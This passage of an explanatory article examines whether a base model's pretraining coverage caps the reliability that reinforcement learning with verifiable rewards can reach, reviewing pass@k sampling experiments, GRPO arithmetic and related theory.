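# Pretraining coverage as a ceiling on the reliability that post-training can reach

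## The argument and what it predicts

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces the base model. All later training is called post-training. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions from people or another model, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and training makes rewarded attempts more likely.

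Post-training for mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can check usually takes the form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model samples several answers to a prompt. A program compares each answer with a known solution, or runs its code against tests, and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training algorithm then makes the rewarded answers more probable. Each complete sampled attempt is called a rollout. A rollout can be a page of algebra or an hour's work by an agent, which is a model that acts through software tools.

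This procedure works only on answers that the model has already produced, so if a base model never succeeds at a task, RLVR may have nothing to strengthen. Pretraining would then set the limit on how reliable post-training can make the model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) bluntly claims that RLVR makes a model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, but lets it solve essentially none that it couldn't solve before.

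Engineers count reliability in nines. A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. The number of nines is −log₁₀ of the failure rate, so 97% is about 1.5 nines. If, as suspected, pretraining coverage limits the reliability that post-training can reach, developers have to prepare for each nine during pretraining.

### Capability and consistency

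The debate uses two measures with confusingly similar names. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced for customer-service agents, is the chance that all k succeed. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights and succeeds 70% of the time. Its pass@3 is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, while its pass^3 is 0.7³, or 34.3%. That success rate may be good enough for a programmer who can test three drafts and keep the one that works, but it is unlikely to be good enough for an airline.

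With a single attempt, pass@k and pass^k both equal pass@1, the average success rate. An agent with an average of 97% might succeed 97% of the time on every task, in which case pass^10 is 74% and pass@10 is practically 100%. Or it might always succeed on 97% of the tasks and never on the other 3%, in which case pass@k and pass^k are both 97% for any k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) formalizes this distinction by giving each task its own success probability for a given agent. Drawing tasks at random gives a distribution of these probabilities, and pass@1 is its mean. The ceiling argument concerns the second kind of failure, in which the agent never succeeds on some tasks however many times it retries.

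Researchers estimate coverage, the probability that a model gives to correct answers, using pass@k at large k, often in the hundreds. Training that raises pass@1 but leaves large-k pass@k unchanged, or lowers it, has sharpened the model by shifting probability among answers it could already produce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) counts training as expansion, a movement of the boundary of what the model can solve, if the model solves problems after training that it could not solve before with the same large sampling budget. By this test, the results in *What Broke & Why* show sharpening. Its trained version of Qwen3-14B, an open model, gained 2.1 percentage points at pass@1, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already reported the same pattern across several model families in *Does Reinforcement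 Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

### When every rollout fails

The suspicion has a precise basis in the arithmetic of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common RLVR algorithm. For each prompt the model samples a group of G rollouts. The algorithm takes the mean and standard deviation of their rewards and gives each rollout an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

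Training then raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If one rollout in eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the update. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) works through this algebra, including the case of eight successes, where every advantage is also zero.

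How often does a hard task escape the zero? If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group contains at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^G

With G = 8, the chance that a group contains at least one correct sample is 57% when p is 0.1, 7.7% when p is 0.01, and 0.8% when p is 0.001. At 0.8%, about 124 of every 125 groups are wasted.

The training run in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) draws 128 prompts per step and samples 8 rollouts for each. The training set, DAPO-Math-17k, has about 17,000 problems, and the final checkpoint comes at step 460, so an average problem comes up three or four times and gets about 28 rollouts. If p stays at 0.001 for a problem, the chance of at least one success in the entire run is less than 3%. For an even chance, p would have to be about 0.025.

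But a model can start to solve problems it at first always failed. In the same study, the average success rate of one model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 7.1% at the first step to about 50%, while the share of rollouts without a valid final answer fell from 41% to 3%. The model presumably failed some seemingly hopeless problems because it did not finish its answers properly, and practice on other problems could fix that.

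GRPO is also very slow to raise a model's reliability on a task from 99.9% to 99.99%. At 99.9%, only 0.8% of groups of eight samples contain a failure, and only those groups provide a training signal. Coverage doesn't cause this slowdown, but on a chart of reliability against training time, the slowdown would look much like a coverage ceiling.

A group with no successes produces zero gradient only because each rollout is compared with its own group. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group mean with a fixed reference, so that every failure scores −1 whatever the other rollouts did. A group of eight failures then pushes probability away from all eight answers. The paper includes a proof that, on average, a small step in this direction raises the chance of success, p, as long as p is above zero. The effect is weak when successes are rare, because it depends on how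 fast p responds to changes in the network's weights, and that response shrinks as p does.

### The premises and the bound

Getting from this arithmetic to a ceiling on reliability takes several more steps, which defenders of the view often treat as one. Let p₀(x) be the base model's success rate on task x, and let τ be the threshold, set by the sampling budget, below which a success is unlikely ever to appear in training. The argument has four premises.

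1. Training on a task has an effect only if some rollout on that task succeeds (the signal premise).
2. Where p₀(x) is above τ, training lifts the success rate to near-certainty (the lift premise).
3. Where p₀(x) is below τ, the success rate stays near zero, whatever the model learns from other tasks (the no-spillover premise).
4. Only pretraining can move a task from below τ to above it (the source premise).

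Call a task covered if p₀(x) is above τ, and let c be the covered fraction, weighting each task by how often it comes up. After training, the success rate is at most 1 on covered tasks and at most about τ on the rest. Overall reliability R therefore satisfies

R ≤ c + (1 − c)τ

The last term is tiny. With 97% of tasks covered and τ = 0.001, the bound is 97.003%, or 1.5 nines. More training of the same kind can't raise the model to two nines. The base model would have to cover 99% of the tasks for that, and 99.9% for three nines.

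The bound follows from the signal and no-spillover premises, and would hold even if lift were false. Lift is the premise that puts the trained model at the ceiling rather than below it. If a base model covers 99.9% of tasks but training leaves the average success rate at 90%, the ceiling isn't yet limiting reliability, because better post-training could raise the rate to as much as 99.9% without any change to pretraining. So a study can confirm that RLVR only sharpens and still leave open whether pretraining is limiting reliability.

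Lift can work very well. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested ProRL, a small model with an unusually long course of reinforcement learning, on hard graph-colouring puzzles. The base model solved 12% with one attempt and ProRL solved 96%. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both solved all of them. Post-training cut the single-attempt failure rate from 88% to 4% on puzzles the base model could already solve with enough attempts, but the resulting reliability was still only 1.4 nines.

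Together, the four premises imply that after enough training, the success rate on most individual tasks should be near either 1 or 0. The values of pass@k and pass^k should then be close to each other, and the remaining failures should be on tasks that the base model almost never solved. If a trained agent instead fails occasionally on nearly every task, something other than the ceiling is limiting it.

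### Nines per tenfold increase in compute

The claim about pace needs one more assumption, about how coverage grows. Suppose that the uncovered share of tasks falls as a power of pretraining compute C:

1 − c = a·C^(−b)

Take the negative logarithm of both sides. If the trained model sits at its ceiling, its nines of reliability are

nines = −log₁₀(1 − c) = b·log₁₀ C − log₁₀ a

Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds the same number of nines, b, to coverage. If b were 0.3, a value made up for this example, a model with 97% of its tasks covered would reach 98.5% after a tenfold increase in compute and 99.25% after a hundredfold increase. Reaching two nines (99%) would take about 39 times the original compute. Three nines (99.9%) would take about 84,000 times, because each additional nine requires more than 2,000 times as much compute. If developers increased compute by a constant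 factor every year, nines would arrive at a steady rate, which at least matches the pattern in AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's remark that every nine takes the same amount of work.

A power law of this kind is not plucked from nowhere. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, sampled repeatedly from Pythia, a family of eight small open models, on 128 grade-school mathematics problems. They fitted

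−log(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀·C^(−α)

across about five orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. When pass@k is close to 1, the left-hand side is almost exactly the unsolved share, so with E₀ = 0 this is the same law as above. The exponent α rose from 0.12 for a single attempt to 0.375 for 10,000 attempts, a range that takes in the invented 0.3.

That support is weaker than it looks. With 128 problems, one unsolved problem is already 0.8% of the total, so the experiment could provide almost no evidence about a third nine. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that for a single attempt E₀, the floor that compute does not remove, was large, and that it vanished only at around a hundred attempts. Any floor in the uncovered share would end the straight line. If 1% of tasks stayed uncovered at every scale, for example, pretraining could never yield more than two nines. Although a theorem connects next-token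 prediction to coverage, it does not establish this particular power law.

### Three meanings of "ceiling"

People who argue about whether the base model is a ceiling often have different ceilings in mind.

Taken literally, the word means that a base model gives some correct answers a probability of exactly zero, which is nearly always false. The last layer of a language model is a softmax, a function that gives every token a positive probability, so Wu and colleagues point out that every finite answer has some chance of appearing unless the sampling rules forbid it. Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses an idealised version of GRPO that uses exact averages instead of finite samples. Each round sets the odds of success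 to the base model's odds times a factor greater than one, and the success rate converges to a value above its starting point. The theorem assumes a starting rate above zero, since multiplying zero odds does nothing, but that rate can be as low as one in a trillion.

A more serious meaning is that correct answers are too rare to sample in practice. Wu and colleagues count a question as accessible if its success probability exceeds a chosen positive level, and note that if the true success rate is s, n attempts will include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. On this reading, "the model cannot solve it" always means that it cannot solve it within a given number of attempts. If 1,024 attempts all fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) analyse this kind of ceiling theoretically in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient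 Reinforcement Learning?* They take the largest ratio between the probability that an ideal trained model gives an answer and the probability that the base model gives it, which is roughly the number of samples needed to find a high-reward answer by chance. In their framework, every algorithm that works by sampling from the model needs a number of samples that grows with this ratio, up to a limit that depends on how close training keeps the new model to the old one. Better exploration can reduce the number of reward checks, but not this minimum number of samples.

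The premises above use this reading, with τ as the level. Under it, more rollouts can raise the ceiling without any new pretraining. Ten times as many rollouts per task lower τ about tenfold, which covers every task between the old and new values of τ. The number of nines this adds to reliability depends on how many such tasks there are.

A particular recipe also has its own ceiling, which is the level one algorithm actually reaches with its reward, data and budget. This ceiling can lie well below coverage. Yue and colleagues measured the gap between a trained model's pass@1 and its base model's pass@256, and found it large for all six algorithms they compared. A different recipe can also reach tasks that plain GRPO misses. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes a "dead zone" of problems on which a whole group of rollouts almost always fails, and proposes starting the model partway through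 a reference solution, from where it succeeds often enough to learn. A case for a limit on post-training in general would need many recipes to fail on the same problems, not only plain GRPO.

### Where the premises could give way

The signal premise holds for all-or-nothing rewards. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gets around it by giving partial credit to programs that pass some of their tests, so rollouts differ in reward even when none fully succeeds. The definition of a task also matters. If each of ten steps succeeds half the time, the whole chain succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, so RLVR would look hopeless at first on the chain but not on the separate steps.

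Lift faces a more awkward problem, because it treats the outcome of training on a task as a function of how often the base model solved it. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, found two competition problems that a base model solved 14 times each in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved one of them 105 times in 128 and never solved the other. The result was the same in each half of the attempts, so it was not due to chance. Yang traced the loss of coverage to 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model had solved, on which the trained model kept repeating one wrong answer. If a developer lost 2% to 3% of covered tasks in this way, reliability would stop between 1.5 and 1.7 nines even with perfect coverage.

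Spillover can lower or raise success on other tasks. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models training as a shift of probability among solution strategies that different prompts share. It proves that once strategies specialise, every update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some prompt. In that model, success rates do not rise independently, so the covered fraction is too high an upper bound. By contrast, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports expansion on tasks such as FrozenLake, a grid-navigation game, where trained models stay ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grows. If this holds widely, the no-spillover premise fails for agents, where reliability matters most.

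The premise that coverage comes only from pretraining is false as stated, since supervised fine-tuning can also raise it. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's solutions expands the set of problems a model can solve. Mid-training, a stage of further next-token prediction on data that resembles the later tasks, may also raise coverage. A defender can still make the narrower claim that reward-based training alone cannot raise coverage. That claim is interesting, but it leaves pretraining compute as only one of several ways to gain the next nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%.

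Broken benchmark tasks can also create an apparent ceiling. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that when a frontier model scores 0% over many trials, the cause is usually a broken task, such as one whose tests assume a file path that the instructions never mention. If 3% of a benchmark's tasks were broken like this, every model would show a ceiling at 97%, or 1.5 nines, and neither more pretraining nor better reinforcement learning would legitimately raise it.

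## Sampling base models hundreds of times: the Tsinghua experiment

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University ran the experiment that most of this debate still refers to. They gave the same problems to models before and after RLVR, sampled each model up to 1,024 times per problem, and counted the problems that each solved at least once. The trained models mostly solved fewer problems than the originals, though they should have solved more if training had taught them to solve new ones.

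The developers of GRPO had noticed a similar pattern in 2024, but only on one instruction-tuned model and two mathematics benchmarks. Yue and colleagues wanted to know whether the pattern held across model families, subjects and training algorithms.

### What they sampled

The mathematics experiments used LLaMA-3.1-8B and the 7B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 (sizes in billions of parameters). Most of the trained versions came from other groups, which had applied GRPO to the base models without supervised fine-tuning first. The training problems came from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and MATH, which contains competition problems. Only a correct final answer earned a reward. The test problems ranged in difficulty from GSM8K to AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. For programming and for mathematics with diagrams, training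 straight from a base model tends to be unstable, so most open projects start from an instruction-tuned model. In those areas, the experiments compared the instruction-tuned model with its RLVR-trained version.

Every model answered at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likelier tokens, and with a cut-off that drops the least likely tokens at each step. The experiment therefore measured coverage only under those sampling rules. The base models' prompts contained no worked examples, which usually help such models produce well-formed answers, so the experiment probably understated what they could do.

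To estimate pass@k for a problem, Yue and colleagues drew n samples, counted the c correct ones, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all failures. When k equals n, the formula gives 1 if any sample succeeded and 0 otherwise, so the right-hand end of each curve is simply the share of problems solved at least once. They set n at 128 for most of the mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 for the AIME problems.

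### The curves cross

With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher on every benchmark. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and passed them. On Minerva, a set of 272 undergraduate-level quantitative problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points, or roughly two dozen problems, at k = 128. Two trained models known for strong AIME results began with a lead of nearly 30 points on AIME24 but lost it as k increased. The programming and diagram benchmarks showed the same pattern.

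Results on individual problems show the same pattern. The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME24 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a subset of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the base model solved 23 problems. The trained model solved 20, missing four that the base model had solved and adding one that it hadn't.

If the ceiling argument is right, training should push each problem's success rate towards either 1 or 0. The 7B model's rates on Minerva did move that way, with more problems near 1 after training and fewer around 0.1 or 0.2. But more problems also had a rate of exactly zero, including some that the base model had solved often enough for sampling to find a correct answer. Under the argument's lift premise, training should have raised the rates on those problems.

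Trained models give less varied answers than base models, so 128 samples from a trained model may contain fewer distinct attempts. To test whether this explains the loss in pass@k, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower randomness explains only part of the loss.

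### Lucky guesses

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and more attempts make this more likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of guessing the right one at least once.

Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether correct answers came from sound reasoning. On GSM8K, they took the problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time and read every chain of thought (the written reasoning before the answer) that led to a correct result. The base model had solved 25 such problems, and at least one chain was sound for 24 of them. The trained model had a sound chain for 23 of 25. On AIME24, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally get right without reasoning, and the curves kept their shape on the remaining 18. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a sound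 chain for five of six problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Correct programs are harder to guess, since they have to pass every test, and the curves crossed on programming problems too.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same formula as pass@K but counts a sample as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning are right. There were too many chains to read by hand, so they used an 8B model as the judge and ran it several times on each chain. They reported results separately for accepting a chain if any run approved it, if a majority did, and if all did. They compared the Qwen2.5-32B base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR-trained version of it.

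The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was widest on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised them. The models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and training did not improve results on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attributed the Minerva result to its physics problems and free-form answers, which the training data lacked.

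Some of the base model's coverage on AIME is therefore probably guesswork. The amount is hard to estimate because each AIME set has only 30 problems and the judge is a small model that sometimes contradicts itself. Wen and colleagues also define correct reasoning as accurate and complete, so a base model that skips steps but reaches the right answer can fail the test even if its approach was correct.

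They also offer a theorem to explain why a reward for answers should improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and p_c the share of chains that are sound. For a large group of rollouts with a reward standard deviation of σ, the average GRPO advantage of a sound chain is

(1 − p_c)(α − β) / σ

which is positive whenever α exceeds β. The proof assumes that the group contains both successes and failures, so it offers no way around a group in which every rollout fails. It is a theorem about lift, and leaves the ceiling where it was.

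Wen and colleagues' training logs show that after about 180 steps, their model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning. GRPO gets no signal from groups in which every answer is right, so the reward does nothing to correct that reasoning. A model can therefore look reliable on such problems and still fail on a new problem where the same flaw leads to a wrong answer.

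### Whether the base model already contained the reasoning

Yue and colleagues went further than counting answers. They argued that the base model already contained the trained model's reasoning, and tested this with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(token t | the tokens before it))

for a text of T tokens. They took two AIME24 problems, sampled 16 responses to each from the base model and 16 from the trained one, and measured the perplexity of all of them under the base model. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the base model's own range. To the base model, they looked like its more typical work.

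The perplexity analysis is the weakest part of the paper. It covers only two problems, and perplexity averages over tokens, so a response that restates the question or spells out routine algebra scores well even if its one decisive step is very surprising. Low perplexity also doesn't mean that the base model would often produce the response. For example, a hypothetical 1,000-token response with a very low perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about 10^−79. Coverage depends on the combined probability of all correct responses, which repeated sampling measures directly and perplexity does not.

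The comparison with distillation, which here means supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions written by a stronger model, is more informative. Yue and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model with three versions of it: one instruction-tuned, one trained with RLVR, and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The distilled model's pass@k curve lay well above the base model's throughout. So a 7B network could learn to solve more problems than the base model did, but RLVR on its own samples had not taught it to.

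The distillation result supports the signal premise, because the distilled model learned from successes that it would not have sampled itself. It also shows that a developer with access to a stronger teacher can add coverage after pretraining, although the teacher's developer still needed a source for that coverage.

### Six algorithms, one gap

Yue and colleagues measured how far training falls short of the possible ceiling set by base coverage. They defined a sampling efficiency gap, the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1, and computed it for GRPO and five other algorithms. The algorithms differ mainly in the baseline they use to judge each rollout. The researchers used each one to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-style problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark, with 8 rollouts per problem. The table gives results on 821 held-out problems, together with those of a longer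 GRPO run.

| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) | Gap to base pass@256 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 58.9 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 44.0 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 42.3 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 45.3 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 41.0 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 41.1 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 42.6 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 42.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 40.8 |

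The algorithms perform almost equally, and all of them fall more than 40 points short of the 69.1% ceiling. In nines, the ceiling is about 0.5 and the best of these models reaches about 0.14, so base coverage did not limit them.

The gap partly overstates the algorithms' shortfall, because a problem that the base model solves once in 256 attempts has a 63% chance of counting towards pass@256 but only a 3% chance of producing a success in a group of eight rollouts. The training problems give a fairer comparison, since the 450-step run gave each one about 230 rollouts, nearly as many as the 256 samples in the test. On those problems, training raised pass@1 from 9.9% to 42.5%, still about 25 points below the base model's pass@256 of 67.2%. The lift premise therefore fails badly in the experiment that defenders of the ceiling cite most often.

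The table also includes results that don't fit the paper's main claim. At 256 attempts, models trained with three of the six algorithms slightly outperform the base model on the held-out problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, models trained with all six do. The clear losses come with longer training. Between steps 150 and 450, GRPO's pass@1 on the held-out problems rose by 3.2 points, while its pass@256 fell by 4.4 points.

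### Short runs, small models and very large k

Critics quickly objected that a few hundred training steps on models of at most 32B parameters are weak evidence about frontier systems, whose developers train for much longer on many more kinds of task. The objection is partly fair, but Yue and colleagues did try some obvious remedies. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@128 slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Adding a penalty for drifting from the base model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. Training for longer also reduced coverage, at least up to 450 steps, though much longer runs have given different results on some tasks. Prior supervised fine-tuning, which other researchers blame for sharpening, cannot explain the mathematics results, since those runs started from base models.

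Coverage doesn't always shrink, even in small models. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed the open model OLMo-2-1B through its RLVR training on grade-school problems. From step 200 to step 2,600, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They sampled 128 problems this deeply, so the pass@256 gain is a rise from 121 solved to 124, which is too small to prove expansion. They also had no measurement from before reinforcement learning began, so they would have missed any early loss.

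The curves here cross at a k of tens or hundreds, which is practical to sample, so another objection, that pass@k means nothing when k is enormous, doesn't apply to them. It does apply to the looser claim that everything a trained model can do was "already in" its base model, which can't be tested without specifying a value of k.

### Problems gained and lost

A fall in pass@256 combines the problems a model gains with those it loses. A model that gains 50 problems and loses 60 has the same fall as one that gains none and loses 10, but only the second fits the claim that RLVR never reaches new problems. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore counted gains and losses separately in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*.

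They begin with an argument about where an update can help. If p is the success rate on a problem, the effect on pass@k of a small increase in p is

k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

For k = 256, this is 256 when p is zero and about 4 × 10^−13 when p is 1/8. So once a problem has produced one success in a group of eight, its pass@256 is already approximately 1. Further training on it can make the model more consistent but cannot expand what the model solves in 256 attempts. Each update still shifts probability towards the answers the model already prefers, on this problem and on others. Yuan and colleagues call such updates overtraining in terms of coverage.

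Their runs fit this description. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 MATH problems. Over the last 15 passes, average accuracy (pass@1) on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The base model solved 711 of the 976 held-out problems at least once in 256 attempts and never solved the other 265. After two passes of training, the model solved 70 of those 265. By the end of training, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the original 711.

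Some of the 38 gains may be due to chance, since a problem with a tiny but unchanged success rate can easily have no successes in one set of 256 samples and one in the next. If the rate has not changed, each success is equally likely to fall in either set, so the chance that all c successes fall in the later set is about 1 in 2^c, or 3% for five. Three of the 38 gained problems had five or more successes, and with nearly a thousand problems tested, chance alone could produce that many. Of the 152 lost problems, 32 had five or more successes under the base model. Chance would produce gains and losses in equal numbers, so it cannot explain that imbalance.

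Yuan and colleagues also note that 68 of the 265 problems counted as solved at two consecutive checkpoints. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a problem with a steady success rate of 1 in 256 would count as solved at any two checkpoints about 40% of the time. The losses in this study are well established, while the gains from ordinary training are plausible but have little evidence behind them.

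Their more striking experiment changes which problems the model learns from. The model still attempts every problem eight times, but each training run updates only on problems with a set number of successes, either zero, one, four or eight. Plain GRPO would learn nothing from problems with zero successes, so Yuan and colleagues gave each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average, which makes all eight wrong answers less likely. The zero-success run raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. The runs restricted to problems with more successes tended to lower it, and the drop grew with the number of successes.

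The model improved its coverage by training only on groups in which it had failed every time, which contradicts the signal premise as stated. This does not show that the model solved problems beyond its base model's reach, because eight failures are poor evidence that a problem is out of reach. A model with a 90% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts will still fail all eight attempts in a group about 93% of the time. Making a few dominant wrong answers less likely on such problems would make rare correct ones more likely, so pass@256 would rise even if the model learned nothing new.

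### Losing the rarely solved problems

Ordinary training also seems to do its damage on those rarely solved problems. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, sorts problems by the base model's success rate and defines a boundary group of problems that the model solves less than 10% of the time but has a better than 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. Most GRPO groups for these problems contain no success, so they give no training signal. Updates from other problems still change the shared weights, and the model can lose the rare correct line of reasoning before training samples and rewards it.

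Zhou tested this with a method that drops the GRPO update for any training problem the frozen base model fails in all eight attempts, and instead penalises the model for moving away from the base model's answers. Over three training runs on Omni-MATH, ordinary GRPO reached 25.1% at pass@1 and 68.3% at pass@256, while Zhou's method reached 29.0% and 73.0%. The base model scored 10.2% and 69.1%. On a separate set of 3,000 problems, GRPO lowered pass@256 on the boundary group by 39 points, and Zhou's method left it roughly unchanged.

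The direction of Zhou's result is more believable than its size. Zhou reports an average of 654 lost problems in the boundary group but only 201 overall, and these can't both be counts from the same set. The base model's scores also match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, so they don't look like an independent measurement.

Yuan and colleagues raised coverage by training only on problems with no success in eight attempts, while Zhou raised it by withholding the reward from nearly the same problems. These seemingly opposite methods both keep the model from settling on one wrong answer to a problem it rarely solves. Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, pursue a similar aim by steering training towards weights where small changes reduce the reward only slightly. They report higher pass@256 with single-attempt accuracy preserved.

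### When a gain in pass@1 must cost something

If these repairs work, is the loss of coverage just a flaw in ordinary GRPO? *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* argues that it is a price. In its model, a language model has a fixed set of solution strategies. It uses strategy j with probability w_j, and strategy j solves prompt x with probability q_xj, so the success rate on that prompt is

p_x = Σ w_j · q_xj

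Training multiplies each strategy's probability w_j by a factor that grows with that strategy's average success over all prompts, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose one strategy solves only 70% of the prompts, a second solves only the other 30%, and the base model uses each half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@256 is practically 100%. If training raises the first strategy's share to 99.9%, pass@1 rises to almost 70%. But the model then uses the second strategy only 0.1% of the time, so its success rate on the prompts that need that strategy drops to 0.1% per sample, and overall pass@256 falls to about 77%.

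The theorem holds when each strategy has some group of prompts that only it can solve. Any update that takes probability from a strategy then lowers the success rate on its prompts. A weaker version lets other strategies solve those prompts occasionally. The paper shows that being best on some prompts isn't enough, using a counterexample with three strategies. Each is best on its own prompt, but the third is nearly as good as the other two on their prompts. Shifting probability to the third strategy raises pass@1 without lowering the success rate on any prompt.

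Training can lower success on some prompts without making the pass@k curves cross. For a crossing, the paper adds the condition that the base model's hardest prompts depend entirely on strategies with below-average success overall. Training then lowers success on the prompts that determine pass@k at large k. If a generally successful strategy also occasionally solves the hardest prompts, the curves may never cross. These losses occur only when prompts share strategies, because idealised training would never lower success on any prompt if each had its own separate probabilities.

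These conditions are reasonable, but the result depends mostly on two other assumptions in the model. The first is that the strategies are fixed, so training can neither invent nor improve one. This comes close to assuming the conclusion that reinforcement cannot widen what a model solves. The second is that the strategy probabilities are the same for every prompt, whereas a real language model reads the prompt first. In the example above, a model that learned to distinguish the two kinds of prompt could use the right strategy on each and reach 100% at pass@1 with no tradeoff. High reliability presumably depends on learning to choose in this way, which the theorem does not account for.

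The evidence so far suggests that the trade-off between pass@1 and pass@256 is real but smaller than it appears with ordinary GRPO. Yuan and colleagues built a method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes and ignores those solved at least half the time. Its pass@256 matched or beat the base model's on all four benchmarks. Its pass@1 was below that of the best alternative by about 2 points on three benchmarks and about 1 point on the fourth. Even that loss may be too large for a developer who cares only about the first answer.

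### The ceiling after training

The bound on reliability uses c, the share of tasks that the base model covers. If training removes coverage, the bound should use what remains:

c after training = c − share lost + share gained

Yuan and colleagues measured a fall in coverage at 256 attempts from 72.8% to 61.2%, which lowers the ceiling from 0.57 nines to 0.41. Further training of the same kind would start from this lower coverage.

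Pass@256 also barely changes across the high success rates that engineers measure in nines. A problem that a model solves 5% of the time has a pass@256 of 99.9998%, practically the same as one that it solves 99.9% of the time. Training that raised the success rate on every problem from 5% to 99.9% would add almost three nines of reliability with almost no effect on pass@256, and a drop from 99.9% to 5% would be just as hard to detect. Detecting either change requires the success rate on each problem, which Yue and colleagues reported for Minerva.

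A single training run can even raise reliability while lowering its ceiling. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model with GRPO, its pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 64.5% to 77.5%, or from 0.45 nines to 0.65, but its pass@256 fell from 96.2% to 93.0%. The share of problems unsolved after 256 attempts nearly doubled, and the ceiling dropped from 1.4 nines to under 1.2.

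## What the coverage theorem proves

The sampling experiments measure a base model's coverage but don't explain where it comes from. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain this mathematically. They define a precise version of coverage and prove that it controls how well repeated sampling works, and that next-token prediction improves it, often faster than the training loss would suggest.

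### The coverage profile

Their measure compares a model with a reference source of good answers. For a prompt x, the reference gives answer y with probability π(y|x), and the model gives it with probability π̂(y|x). Draw a prompt at random and take the reference's answer to it. The coverage profile at scale N is the chance that the reference was at least N times likelier than the model to give that answer:

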